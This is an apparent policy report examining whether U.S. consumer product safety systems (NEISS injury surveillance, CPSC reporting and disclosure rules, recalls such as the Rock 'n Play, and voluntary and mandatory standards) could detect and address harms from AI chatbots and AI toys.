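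The narrative is the most promising part of the record because analysts can search it for things that have no code. In *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)*, CPSC suggests searching bicycle accidents for the word "eating", and an analyst could similarly search for "chatbot", but only narratives that contain the word would turn up. According to *About Nonfatal Injury Data* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), coders learn to transcribe what medical staff recorded and not to interpret it. The patient or her parents would therefore have to mention the chatbot, the doctor would have to think it worth writing down, and the coder would have to fit it into 400 characters. A doctor treating a wound in a busy emergency department may never ask what the patient had been doing on her phone for the past six months.

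The CPSC could reasonably leave out self-harm when it regulated only ordinary goods, because counting those cases would make kitchen knives look more hazardous than they are. But a chatbot may be alleged to have influenced a person's decision to harm himself, and excluding self-harm removes the cases an investigator would need to test that allegation.

Psychological harm without a physical injury fits even less well. The manual defines injury as damage to the body from energy, such as heat or mechanical force, or from a lack of something essential, such as oxygen. Coders must also report illnesses and symptoms whose onset is associated with a product, so they might conceivably include a panic attack that followed a frightening conversation with an AI toy. The harm can build up over time, as in the manual's example of carpal tunnel syndrome after a week of hammering. But all the manual's examples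 of this kind are physical, such as rashes and asthma attacks, and different coders would probably make different choices.

NEISS should work better for accidents. If an adult followed a chatbot's advice to mix two cleaning products and inhaled the fumes, the coordinator would select the case and code the cleaners, and the chatbot might appear in the narrative. If an AI toy burned a child, the coordinator would probably code it as an ordinary toy injury. Analysts would have a fair chance of noticing a faulty battery but very little chance of noticing dangerous advice from the toy.

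The other sources would do little to fill the gap. Schroeder's list of causes of product-related deaths has no category for suicide. A medical examiner who read a teenager's messages might mention a chatbot, and a parent could file a complaint, but the CPSC would then have to decide whether it had authority over the product. The agency may well be most likely to hear of such a death from news reports, in which case it would learn of it no sooner than the public does.

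One part of NEISS used to include cases like the 15-year-old's. In 2000 the CPSC and the CDC set up the All Injury Program, which recorded injuries of every kind, including suicide attempts and injuries that involved no product. In early 2020 it operated in 66 of the 96 NEISS hospitals. Other agencies used the records, and a chatbot would still have appeared in them only if the medical staff had written it down.

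### Losses in 2025 and 2026

The All Injury Program ended in 2025. An April 11 email to hospitals and contractors cited staff and budget cuts at the CDC, according to Carrier Management (2025). An unnamed source expected the change to reduce the data collected through NEISS by 20 to 65 percent. The upper end looks plausible, since only 450,000 of the roughly 1.15 million visits hospitals had been reporting each year involved consumer products, and removing the rest would cut the total by 61 percent. The CPSC kept the product cases it needs for its traditional work but lost the data most relevant to self-harm.

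The sample of hospitals was shrinking as well. The CPSC drew a new sample in 2021, its first since 1997, and used it for national estimates from 2024. The CPSC says 18 hospitals left during the change, including eight from the new sample that chose not to continue. By July 2026 the agency put the number of participating hospitals at roughly 70. With fewer hospitals, each one represents more of the country, which makes the estimates less precise.

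The agency's leadership changed at the same time. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic commissioners without giving a cause. A court reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court allowed the dismissals to stand while the case continued. The Republican commissioner Douglas Dziak then resigned, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only member (Millar, Stamenova-Dancheva and Stein, 2025). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, and overturned the precedent that had protected members of such commissions from dismissal without cause. Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) concludes that the president could now probably dismiss CPSC commissioners at will. Feldman welcomed the ruling in his *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision*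 (2026), saying that it makes officials with executive power accountable to an elected president. Richard Trumka, one of the dismissed commissioners, told CBS News that more than a dozen proposed safety rules had stalled since the dismissals.

The Commission has its quorum back, but it still has fewer people to read its data. One in five career employees left in the first 16 months of Trump's second term, according to a KFF Health News analysis cited in *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), a Consumer Federation of America article. NEISS relies on analysts to notice something odd among hundreds of reports a day, so losing that many employees could weaken detection even if every hospital kept reporting.

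### The dispute over NEISS-R

The CPSC plans to address these weaknesses with a redesign called NEISS-Remodel, or NEISS-R, which it announced on July 22, 2026. The CPSC (2026) said the existing system was designed for the age of paper records and had no participating hospitals in 14 states. NEISS-R would replace hand coding with electronic transfer of hospital records and include hospitals in all 50 states. The agency expects the new system to detect rare and fast-moving hazards much sooner and to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. It also promised to collect only the data it needs and to support the removal of identifying details before records reach the CPSC.

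There is a good case for modernizing because more hospitals would make the estimates more precise, and software could read every record without waiting for a coder. But the gain in speed may be smaller than the announcement suggests. Coders already had to submit their data within five days, and in the crib and magnet cases, most of the delay came after detection. The number of hospitals matters more than the number of states. A probability sample can give sound national estimates with no hospital in Alaska, though it could miss a hazard specific to Alaska. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reports that an internal memo set a goal of at least 100 hospitals by the end of 2026. That would bring the sample back to its intended size, which is still too small to catch most rare hazards reliably.

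The objections are mainly to the agency's methods. Seitz and colleagues reported that a CPSC official had insisted that hospitals send identifiable records of all emergency patients, with names, addresses and diagnoses, to a private contractor, Konza Health. The agency wanted records of most injuries, including suicide attempts and reactions to childhood vaccines. Konza's representatives told hospitals that taking part was "mandatory" or "required". On its *NEISS* web page, the CPSC argued that hospitals had to share data with it on request under federal rules against "information blocking", which penalize health care organizations for obstructing the exchange of electronic records.

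In August the CPSC retreated. Robles (2026), in *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records*, reported that it was assuring hospitals that participation was voluntary. A letter to Feldman published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on September 3 pointed out that the agency had also removed the information-blocking argument from its website without acknowledging the change. The letter called on the CPSC to suspend the project and raised several further objections:

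- The agency had asked for data on some 10,000 conditions, including contact with stingrays, many of them unrelated to any consumer product.
- The contractor's draft agreement promised to delete identifiable records after 30 days, but Feldman had said in an interview that it would keep some contact details for up to six months.
- Federal health privacy law generally stops applying once records leave the hospital, and the CPSC had mishandled the personal information of about 30,000 people between 2017 and 2019.
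- The agency had not completed the public notice and comment that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before a large data collection.

The letter slightly overstates how free of identifying details the old NEISS was. It cites an instruction in the 2025 manual not to transmit names, birthdates or addresses. In the 2020 edition, a similar instruction applied only to the narrative, and coders entered the date of birth in a separate field. Still, hospitals sent names and addresses only for the cases the CPSC chose to follow up, fewer than one percent of the total.

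An automated system has some use for identifying details. NEISS counts an injury once however many visits it leads to, so the software must recognize returning patients, and investigators need telephone numbers to arrange interviews. But a scrambled patient number could identify repeat visits, and hospitals could supply contact details for selected cases, as they did before. The agency has not publicly explained why it needs every patient's name and address to achieve the wider coverage it wants.

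The complaint about scope is harder to settle. Investigators would need records of suicide attempts to find out whether chatbots contribute to self-harm, but the CPSC did not give this reason in its July announcement. Critics have good reason to ask why an agency that regulates products such as lawn mowers wants these records. If hospitals and patients distrust the system, its data may also get worse.

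The dispute was still open on November 9, 2026, when Representative Jan Schakowsky, Senator Blumenthal and two other members of Congress demanded answers from Feldman, as Schakowsky's office announced in *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026). They added a concern about the use of AI to analyze patient records and warned that changes in data collection could affect the agency's rulemaking. The second warning has some merit, because the agency will need a way to tell a real rise in injuries from one produced by the new method. When it changed its sample of hospitals in 2024, it ran the old and new samples side by side for a year to compare them.

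## What companies must report and what agencies may disclose

Companies often hear about a hazard before the CPSC does, because customers complain to the manufacturer. NEISS does not collect those complaints. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report evidence of serious hazards to the CPSC, and Section 6(b) limits what the CPSC may then tell the public about a named product. Both applied to the Rock 'n Play, an infant sleeper that Fisher-Price sold for almost ten years while babies died in it. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report for the House Oversight Committee's Democratic chair, gives the fullest account of the case, based on company documents and interviews with Fisher-Price and CPSC employees.

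### The duty to report

The duty falls on manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. The U.S. Congress required them to report when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product

- breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the CPSC has relied on instead of writing a rule;
- breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces;
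- has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard; or
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A substantial product hazard is a defect, or a violation of a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Whether a defect creates such a risk depends on factors that include its pattern, the number of defective units sold and the severity of the risk. A moderately dangerous defect can therefore qualify if millions of units were sold, and a deadly defect can qualify even if only a few thousand were.

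The Act requires a company to report "immediately" once its information reasonably supports one of the four conclusions, even without proof that the product hurt anyone. The CPSC's regulations interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours. But the company is the first to judge whether its information supports one of those conclusions.

The maker of an AI toy has this duty, but a chatbot developer may not, because it is unclear whether the Act covers software or psychological harm.

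The CPSC can seek a civil penalty from a company that knowingly fails to report. Knowledge includes presumed knowledge, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CPSC's 2024 Year in Review*, so a company that doesn't read its complaint files still risks a penalty. Since January 2022, the maximum has been $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, under the CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The next adjustment was due by December 1, 2026.

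Some companies have waited a long time to report. Peloton had received more than 150 reports of its treadmill pulling people underneath, including one of a child's death, before it notified the agency. It agreed to pay $19 million (Insurance Journal, 2023). That exceeds the penalty cap for one series of violations, presumably because the settlement also covered the distribution of recalled treadmills. In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech agreed to pay $16.875 million over another treadmill. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, Feldman (2026) said the firm had reported late despite hundreds of incidents and had already paid two penalties for similar failures.

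Capped penalties probably deter small companies much more than large ones. Royal Sovereign agreed to a civil penalty of $16,025,000, then the maximum, and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was fined another $8 million. The business closed permanently, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026). The Rock 'n Play, by contrast, brought in at least $200 million, more than 11 times the current maximum for a series of violations. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would abolish the cap on a series and raise the cap on a single violation to $250,000. Higher caps may have little effect if the CPSC rarely brings cases. It reached only two penalty settlements in fiscal year 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano,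 Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle* (2026).

### Limits on naming a product

Section 6(b) applies when the public could readily work out which manufacturer a disclosure is about. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The CPSC sends the company a summary of what it plans to publish, at least 15 days ahead, and invites comments.
2. It takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act. If the company asks, the CPSC may have to publish its comments as well.
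3. If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to release it, the agency gives at least five more days' notice.
4. The company can ask a federal court to block the release. The court must rule within 30 days if the CPSC requests a fast decision.

These periods add up to about 50 days. The rules are stricter for information that a company submits under Section 15(b). The CPSC may publish it only if the company agrees, if the agency has issued a formal complaint or accepted a written settlement, or if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require quicker disclosure.

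The limits do not apply when the CPSC has gone to court over an imminent hazard or has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule. The CPSC can therefore speak much more freely about products that violate an existing rule than about a new type of product that no rule covers. Another exception covers information in a rulemaking, but it does not lift the stricter limits on companies' own hazard reports. SaferProducts.gov partly gets around the restrictions by publishing reports from consumers, health professionals and government agencies, but Congress did not include companies' hazard reports.

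The industry defends Section 6(b) by arguing that unproven reports can ruin a product. An official warning can destroy sales within days, and customers may not return after a retraction, even though the Act requires the CPSC to publicize it in a manner equivalent to the warning. Reports can also be wrong. When the CPSC asked Fisher-Price about 15 deaths in the Rock 'n Play, the company replied that one of them had involved a different product. Some infants die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), an unexplained death associated with sleep, wherever they sleep, so a few deaths in a product that millions of families own do not by themselves show that it is dangerous. Companies may also report more willingly if they expect the CPSC to keep their reports confidential.

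Critics reply that the deaths silence can cause are worse than the sales a company loses to a false alarm. Eliot Kaye, then a CPSC commissioner, told Congress in 2019 that "people die because of Section 6(b)". David Friedman, a former acting head of the federal car safety agency, called the provision a "gag" and "a dangerous anomaly among federal safety agencies". He said the car safety agency could call for the recall of millions of deadly Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. The comparison with cars is a good argument because false alarms can hurt carmakers too, yet their regulator works without this restriction.

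The CPSC can still warn people about a named product before a recall. It warned them about Peloton's treadmill in April 2021, a month before Peloton recalled it, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Penalizes Peloton for Reporting and Safety Failure*.

### The Rock 'n Play

A Fisher-Price industrial designer proposed the Rock 'n Play in 2008. Years earlier, her son had slept badly, and his pediatrician had suggested raising his head. The sleeper held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, while other infant beds were flat or sloped by less than ten degrees. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended a firm crib mattress in 2005. In 2006, it warned parents not to leave babies asleep in car seats, which are slightly steeper than the Rock 'n Play.

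Fisher-Price's Safety Committee raised the question of the baby's position three times between August 2008 and February 2009. In October 2008 it rated the design "unacceptable" until the company could "assure proper infant position". None of the committee's members had medical expertise. Fisher-Price never completed research on whether babies could sleep safely at 30 degrees. It consulted one doctor, a family physician, who said the angle was fine. Kitty Pilarz, the executive in charge of product safety, phoned her own pediatricians but did not think they ever called back.

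In 2009 the parents of 62 infants tried the sleeper at home and answered questions the next day. Pilarz said this was more testing than usual, but such a trial could only reveal problems that affect a large share of babies. The deaths eventually reported come to about one for every 47,000 sleepers sold. To find such a rare danger before it killed anyone, Fisher-Price would have had to study how the slope affects a baby's breathing and movement.

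The Rock 'n Play went on sale in the United States in the fall of 2009. The CPSC came close to stopping it in 2010, when it proposed limiting the slope of infant beds to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected, and the CPSC left inclined sleepers out of the mandatory rule and told the company that a voluntary standard should cover them. A committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer wrote that standard, which came out in 2015 and allowed slopes of up to 30 degrees.

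Early warnings came from outside the United States. In June 2010 Australia's consumer regulator told Fisher-Price that promoting the product for sleep was "at odds with widely accepted and promoted best practices". In May 2011 the company received a report from Britain's Royal College of Midwives that advised using the product for no more than two hours a day, and only for play. Canada's health agency insisted that the company call it a "soother", not a "sleeper". Fisher-Price surveyed 327 expectant mothers, found they were more interested in buying a "sleeper", and withdrew the product from Canada. In February 2013 an American pediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote that using it as a routine bed was unsafe. The company replied that it met all applicable standards and that parents with concerns should ask their pediatricians.

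By then Fisher-Price knew of a death. In October 2012 a mother reported that her two-month-old had stopped breathing in the sleeper a year earlier and had recovered when she picked him up. In December the company learned that a 15-week-old had died in a sleeper in September 2011. The autopsy found no specific cause, so the death was classed as SIDS. Fisher-Price tried twice to contact the person who had reported the death, got no further reply, and closed the case in January 2014.

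The CPSC also knew of incidents as early as 2012 but did not raise a concern with the company until February 2018, when it requested a full report. Fisher-Price listed 14 deaths and denied that the product was defective. On the same day, a CPSC official preparing a briefing saw that the agency's own count was higher and wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this."

In April the company presented an analysis by the consulting firm Exponent, which estimated that the risk of death was lower in the Rock 'n Play than in cribs and bassinets. CPSC staff rejected the analysis because Exponent had estimated the number of cribs in use from sales figures, but families hand cribs down and sell them secondhand. The true number was probably much larger, which would make the death rate in cribs lower and the Rock 'n Play look worse by comparison. Staff also thought the comparison didn't properly account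 for the babies' ages.

The CPSC then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to study inclined sleep. In May 2018 it warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and told them to use the restraints, but Section 6(b) kept it from naming the Rock 'n Play. The public learned the name because the agency forgot to remove the names of products and manufacturers from injury data that the magazine Consumer Reports requested in early 2019. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data, and the magazine refused.

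Consumer Reports contacted the CPSC for comment on April 1, 2019. That day the agency sent Fisher-Price a draft warning and gave it 24 hours to respond instead of 15 days. The company proposed a recall on April 4, and the CPSC announced it on April 12.

| Date | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 1 | The 15-week-old reported to Fisher-Price |
| February 2018 | 14 | Fisher-Price's report to the CPSC |
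| February 2018 | 17 | CPSC staff's count on the same day |
| Early April 2019 | At least 29 | Consumer Reports' analysis of CPSC data |
| April 5, 2019 | 10 | The CPSC's public warning, which counted only babies of three months or older who had rolled over since 2015 |
| April 12, 2019 | Over 30 | The recall announcement |
| June 2021 | Over 50 | The House staff report |
| January 2023 | About 100 | The CPSC's second recall announcement |

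The last figure comes from CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). Fisher-Price said in it that it could not confirm the circumstances of some deaths, or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play. The CPSC issued a final rule banning inclined sleepers on June 2, 2021, five days before the House hearing on the staff report. In a later letter, the House Oversight Committee (2022) pointed out that the agency acted only after the committee had announced the hearing.

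### Which step failed

Fisher-Price learned of the 2011 death more than six years before the recall. Five years passed before the CPSC asked for a full report, and another 14 months passed before the recall.

The main failure was that the company and the agency both had reports of harm, but for years neither studied whether the slope contributed to it. In March 2018, a CPSC staff member asked in writing whether the design affected a baby's ability to roll over. Robert Kaye, the agency's head of compliance, told the committee that neither the CPSC nor Mattel, which owns Fisher-Price, had looked into this before.

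Finding the answer was comparatively quick and cheap. Mannen's study cost $248,000 and produced preliminary findings by April 2019. Her team found that babies on an incline had to work their abdominal muscles significantly harder, so a baby who rolled face down would tire sooner and could suffocate. The team also found some evidence that the slope made rolling over easier. The final report, in September 2019, concluded that none of the inclined products the team tested were safe for infant sleep. Fisher-Price could have commissioned similar work in 2008, when its Safety Committee asked about the baby's position.

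Section 6(b) can directly explain only the last 14 months, and probably not all of them. The committee's staff concluded that the law had kept the public uninformed for nearly a year. But the Commission could always have published a finding that safety required disclosure, and it readily shortened the notice period once a magazine was about to publish. The law made it easier for the agency to wait, but the lack of research also gave it a reason to, since in 2018 its staff did not think they had enough evidence of a substantial product hazard.

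The indirect effect of secrecy may have been larger. Secrecy probably kept the count of reported deaths low, which made the case for a warning look weaker. Of the roughly 70 deaths reported after the 2019 recall, at least eight happened after it. Most of the others presumably happened earlier, in families that had not connected the death with the product or did not know where to report it. If the CPSC had named the product sooner, more of these families might have come forward, making the pattern clearer.

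The accidental disclosure probably brought the Rock 'n Play recall forward by some months. The staff report suggests that the product might otherwise still have been on sale in 2021, which seems a little strong. Kaye also cited Mannen's early findings and new reports of deaths as reasons for acting in April 2019, and Mannen's final report would have been hard to ignore.

### Recalls and their limits

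The CPSC negotiates nearly all recalls because forcing one is slow. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company can challenge a recall order in federal court even after the required hearing. The agency seldom seeks emergency action in court. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes a recent exception, in which the government asked a court to block sales of heaters that had allegedly started hundreds of fires.

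Negotiation is much faster when a company is willing. Fisher-Price's recall came eight days after its proposal. The company also has a say in the terms. Fisher-Price first offered to stop sales and send owners a new warning label, which would have left millions of sleepers in use. The CPSC insisted on refunds and refused to include a statement emphasizing that it had found no substantial product hazard. The resulting plan was not binding, so if Fisher-Price had broken it, the CPSC would have had to start the slow procedure.

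Even a well-publicized recall may bring back only a small share of a product. After recalling the Travel-Lite crib, Kolcraft accounted for fewer than a quarter of the units sold. No comparable figure is public for the Rock 'n Play, but many clearly stayed in use. A year after its recall, the Public Interest Research Group published a survey of 376 child care facilities in three states. One in ten of the facilities that cared for babies under a year old still used inclined sleepers, and many had not heard of any recall or safety problem.

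Hoehn-Saric (2023) wrote in *Chair Hoehn-Saric Letter to Mattel CEO, Ynon Kreiz* that CPSC staff had sent websites 3,981 requests to remove listings for the Rock 'n Play in 13 months, about ten a day, although reselling a recalled product is illegal. The pace did not slow after the second announcement in January 2023. Sellers asked about $25 on average, more than some owners could get from Fisher-Price. A family whose baby has outgrown a sleeper has little reason to claim a smaller refund, especially if the baby slept in it without trouble. Even when the CPSC orders a refund, the Act lets the company deduct an allowance for use once the owner has had the product for a year.

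Hoehn-Saric, who chaired the CPSC at the time, urged Mattel to refund the full purchase price and to pay for advertising. That would probably have brought in more sleepers, but could not have reached owners who never saw the notice. Kids2 also recalled a sleeper similar to Fisher-Price's, and at least four of the 15 babies known to have died in it died after the recall (Hoehn-Saric, 2023, *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on the Reannouncement*).

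## Voluntary and mandatory safety standards

Recalls bring back only some of the dangerous products already in homes, so the requirements a product must meet before it goes on sale are important. A voluntary standard is a safety specification that companies and other parties agree on through a standards body, and it is not legally binding. A mandatory standard is one that products must meet by law. In the United States, many mandatory standards for children's products began as voluntary ones.

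### How a standards body works

ASTM International, originally the American Society for Testing and Materials, publishes the main American standards for toys and infant products. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members of such bodies are trade groups, research organizations, consumer advocates and similar parties, all of whom volunteer. A group of members drafts a standard and puts it to a vote. The committee must consider the objections of those who vote against it, and may revise the draft and vote again. Reaching consensus this way often takes several years.

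CPSC staff also often help develop voluntary standards by recommending requirements and giving technical advice. The agency does this more often than it writes its own rules.

Manufacturers know things that nobody else does, such as what a design change would cost and whether a factory could make it. They also have an interest in a standard that their products already meet, as Fisher-Price had with the Rock 'n Play.

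The CPSC cannot take a company to court merely for ignoring a voluntary standard, although it can consider this when deciding whether to act against a product. A federal safety rule generally prevents states from setting their own requirements for the same risk, so voluntary standards usually leave states more room to regulate.

### What the CPSC must find before it writes a rule

The U.S. Congress requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" by companies is likely. Otherwise, the agency can start writing a rule.

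An ordinary rulemaking can begin with a notice that describes the hazard and invites comments. The notice must also invite anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to develop a voluntary one. If the industry completes an adequate standard and the CPSC expects companies to follow it, the agency must end the rulemaking. A standard counts as complete only once the standards body has given it final approval. If no adequate standard appears, the CPSC publishes a proposed rule with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, takes comments in writing and in person, and publishes a final analysis with the rule.

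The final rule must contain findings that

- the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
- it is in the public interest;
- its expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs;
- it imposes the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk;
- any voluntary standard that the industry has adopted and put into practice for the same risk is unlikely to reduce it adequately, or too few companies are likely to comply; and
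- if the rule is a ban, no feasible standard would protect the public.

The agency must also make findings about the nature and degree of the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and the rule's probable effect on their usefulness, cost and availability.

Anyone harmed by the rule, and any consumer or consumer group, can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court may uphold it only if "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. This test is hard to meet for a new hazard, because the agency has to estimate how many injuries a rule would prevent when it may have only a few hundred incomplete reports.

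### The shortcut of 2008

For durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs and walkers, Section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act reversed the preference for voluntary standards. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2009), which proposed one of the first rules under that section, explains that the mandatory standard must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary one, or more stringent if the Commission concludes that this would further reduce the risk of injury. The agency does not have to show that the voluntary standard has failed or that its own rule is the least burdensome available.

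Section 106 similarly made ASTM's existing toy standard, F963, binding. If ASTM added requirements for conversational toys to F963, they could become law the same way.

These standards are also easier to keep up to date. When a standards body revises a standard that the CPSC has adopted under Section 104, the revision can become law 180 days after the agency receives notice of it. ASTM revised its walker standard in 2012, and the CPSC accepted the new version without changes in June 2013. Rules made under either section can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Act's "substantial evidence" requirement does not apply to them.

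This process is fast, but an industry committee usually writes the first draft of the law. A weak voluntary standard would become a weak mandatory one unless the CPSC used its power to strengthen it.

The 2008 Act requires outside testing of products intended mainly for children 12 or younger. For most other regulated products, a company can certify compliance based on its own reasonable testing program.

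Some of the outside laboratories belong to manufacturers or governments, and these must explain how they guard against undue influence. GAO reported in January 2026 that the CPSC had recently begun to analyze safety violations linked to manufacturer-owned laboratories, but not those linked to independent or government ones. It therefore had no systematic way to notice when products tested by one of those laboratories kept failing inspections. The agency had also not reviewed its lead requirements, although the 2008 Act requires it to do so at least every five years. It agreed with GAO's recommendations on both points.

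### Baby walkers

A baby walker is a wheeled frame with a seat that lets a baby who cannot yet walk move at up to four feet per second. The main danger is falling down stairs. The first federal rule, from 1971, dealt with parts that could crush or cut a child's fingers and did not mention falls. ASTM published a voluntary standard in 1986 but did not address stair falls until later.

In August 1994 the CPSC began a rulemaking on stair falls, and its staff started working with ASTM on a solution. The revised voluntary standard came out in 1997. According to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018), it required a walker to be wider than a standard doorway or to have a mechanism that stopped it when a wheel dropped over the edge of a step. In the main test, a falling eight-pound weight pulls a walker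 with a dummy in it across a hardwood table, and the walker fails if it goes over the edge. In 2002 the CPSC dropped its own rulemaking because, with the voluntary standard in place, it could no longer make the required findings. The mandatory standard followed in 2010, after Section 104 removed the need for those findings.

*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) uses NEISS data to track injuries to children under 15 months from 1990 to 2014. An article in The Hospitalist gives some of its annual figures, and the CPSC has published estimates for other years.

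| Year | Estimated injuries treated in emergency departments | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,650 | The Hospitalist | |
| 1992 | 25,700 | CPSC | |
| 1994 | 24,000 | CPSC | CPSC starts a rulemaking |
| 1997 | 14,300 | CPSC | ASTM adds the stair-fall test |
| 2003 | 3,201 | The Hospitalist | |
| 2008 | 2,800 | CPSC | Congress passes Section 104 |
| 2014 | 2,001 | Nationwide Children's Hospital | Four years after the mandatory standard |

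Most of the decline in walker injuries came before the mandatory standard. When the CPSC announced that standard, it suggested that the 1997 voluntary standard might explain the 88 percent decline between 1994 and 2008. This probably gives the voluntary standard too much credit, because injuries had already dropped by 40 percent between 1994 and 1997, when nearly all the walkers in homes must have been older models. The CPSC also drew a new sample of NEISS hospitals in 1997, which may have affected the figures.

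Walkers were also becoming less popular. Annual sales fell from a peak of nearly two million in the early 1990s to about 600,000 in 2005, and the number in use fell by 55 percent between 1996 and 2005. Motoring.co.za's *Education leads to drop in walker injuries*, a news story about an earlier study from the same hospital, partly credits stationary activity centers, which keep a baby busy in one place.

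If injuries had fallen only in line with the number of walkers in use, they would have dropped from 14,300 in 1997 to roughly 6,400 in 2005. The CPSC estimated 2,600 injuries for 2005, so the injury rate per walker fell by about 60 percent.

Sims and colleagues found that stair falls in baby walkers decreased by 91 percent between 1990 and 2003, while all walker injuries decreased by 84.5 percent. If stair falls made up three-quarters of the injuries in 1990, close to their share over the whole study, other walker injuries decreased by about 65 percent. A decline in the number of walkers should reduce stair falls and other injuries, such as burns, by about the same percentage. The much larger decrease in stair falls, which the new design addressed, suggests that the design worked, although stair gates and warnings to parents could have contributed.

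The evidence for the mandatory standard is weaker. Sims and colleagues compared the four years before it with the four years after and found that annual injuries were 22.7 percent lower afterward, a statistically significant difference. But they had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that families were using fewer walkers and that old ones were disappearing from homes. The decline over the longer period from 2003 to 2014 was not statistically significant.

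Still, the rule probably helped, because some companies had ignored the voluntary standard. In 2009 CPSC staff believed, based on limited testing, that three of at least seven suppliers did not comply. The agency had reports of two walker deaths from 2001 to 2003 and one from 2004 to 2008 that apparently involved stairs, all in walkers that did not meet the stair-fall requirements. All ten walkers recalled between 2001 and 2010 were imports, and a mandatory standard made it easier to stop such products at the border.

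The mandatory standard also improved the test. The voluntary version was based on an eight-pound walker, but newer models weighed 11 to 14 pounds. A heavier walker pulled over the same distance reaches the edge more slowly, so the test had probably become easier to pass. The voluntary version also did not specify the type of rope and pulley, so two laboratories could get different results for the same model. Consistent results would be much harder to get for an AI toy, since it may answer the same question differently each time.

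The CPSC had less evidence for other additions. It took a stability test and a parking-brake test from the European standard, although its injury data did not clearly show that they would make walkers safer. The certified walkers it tried already passed both tests.

### Magnet sets

The strong magnets that children swallowed after 2009 came mostly from desk toys for adults. The toy standard already restricted such magnets in toys for children under 14, but sellers could avoid it by marketing magnet sets to adults, as sellers of lawn darts had done. The industry's later voluntary standard for magnet sets relied on packaging, labels and instructions. Manufacturers could hardly weaken the magnets without spoiling the product, because people bought it for the strong attraction.

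In October 2014 the CPSC issued a rule that effectively banned the magnet sets starting in April 2015. A federal appeals court struck it down in November 2016 in *Zen Magnets v. CPSC*, holding that the agency had not adequately explained its findings about the risk of injury and the public's need for the product. One problem was that emergency department records often did not show what kind of magnet a child had swallowed. An analyst may notice a possible hazard from a NEISS narrative that mentions only "a magnet", but such a narrative is weak support for a finding that a court will review.

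As the magnets left the market, the average number of cases reported to US poison centers each year fell by about a third, from 2008–2011 to 2012–2017. It then rose to more than five times that lower average in 2018 and 2019, as the magnets came back. The fall and rise together are better evidence that availability affected the number of cases than a fall alone, because a long-term trend in children's behavior would not explain both. But the decline began before the 2014 rule, when the CPSC was pressing companies to stop sales, so the figures reflect the availability of the magnets more than the rule. The figures also include cases involving magnets from other products, and publicity may have led more parents to call.

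The CPSC issued a new rule in 2022, six years after the court's decision. It covers loose magnets in products such as adult desk toys and jewelry, and requires them to be either too large to swallow or too weak to attract each other through the walls of the intestine.

### Window cords

After more than 20 years of voluntary standards that left children at risk from window cords, the industry adopted a much stronger one in 2018. It required ready-made blinds to have no cords, or only cords that were short or out of a child's reach. Custom-made blinds could still have longer cords.

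In November 2022 the CPSC adopted a mandatory rule for custom-made blinds. It estimated that about nine young children a year were still dying in window cords. The manufacturers' association sued, and in September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule. The court found that the CPSC had not disclosed the incident data behind the rule to the public, had made errors in its analysis of costs and benefits, and had not justified giving companies only about six months to comply. Meanwhile, the industry had tightened its own standard for custom blinds, effective in 2024.

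The effect of any of these standards is difficult to measure. Blinds can hang in a house for decades, so children may still die in old cords long after safe designs are on sale. There are also so few deaths a year that chance alone can cause large swings in the number. The voluntary process did eventually produce a strong requirement, but even for ready-made blinds this took 24 years from the start of the CPSC's talks with the industry.

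### Child-resistant packaging

People may undo the benefit of a safety device, such as a child-resistant medicine cap, by becoming less careful. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and regulations under it now require child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and household chemicals. CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018* reports that deaths of children under five from these products fell from 216 in 1972 to an average of about 24 a year in 2016 to 2018.

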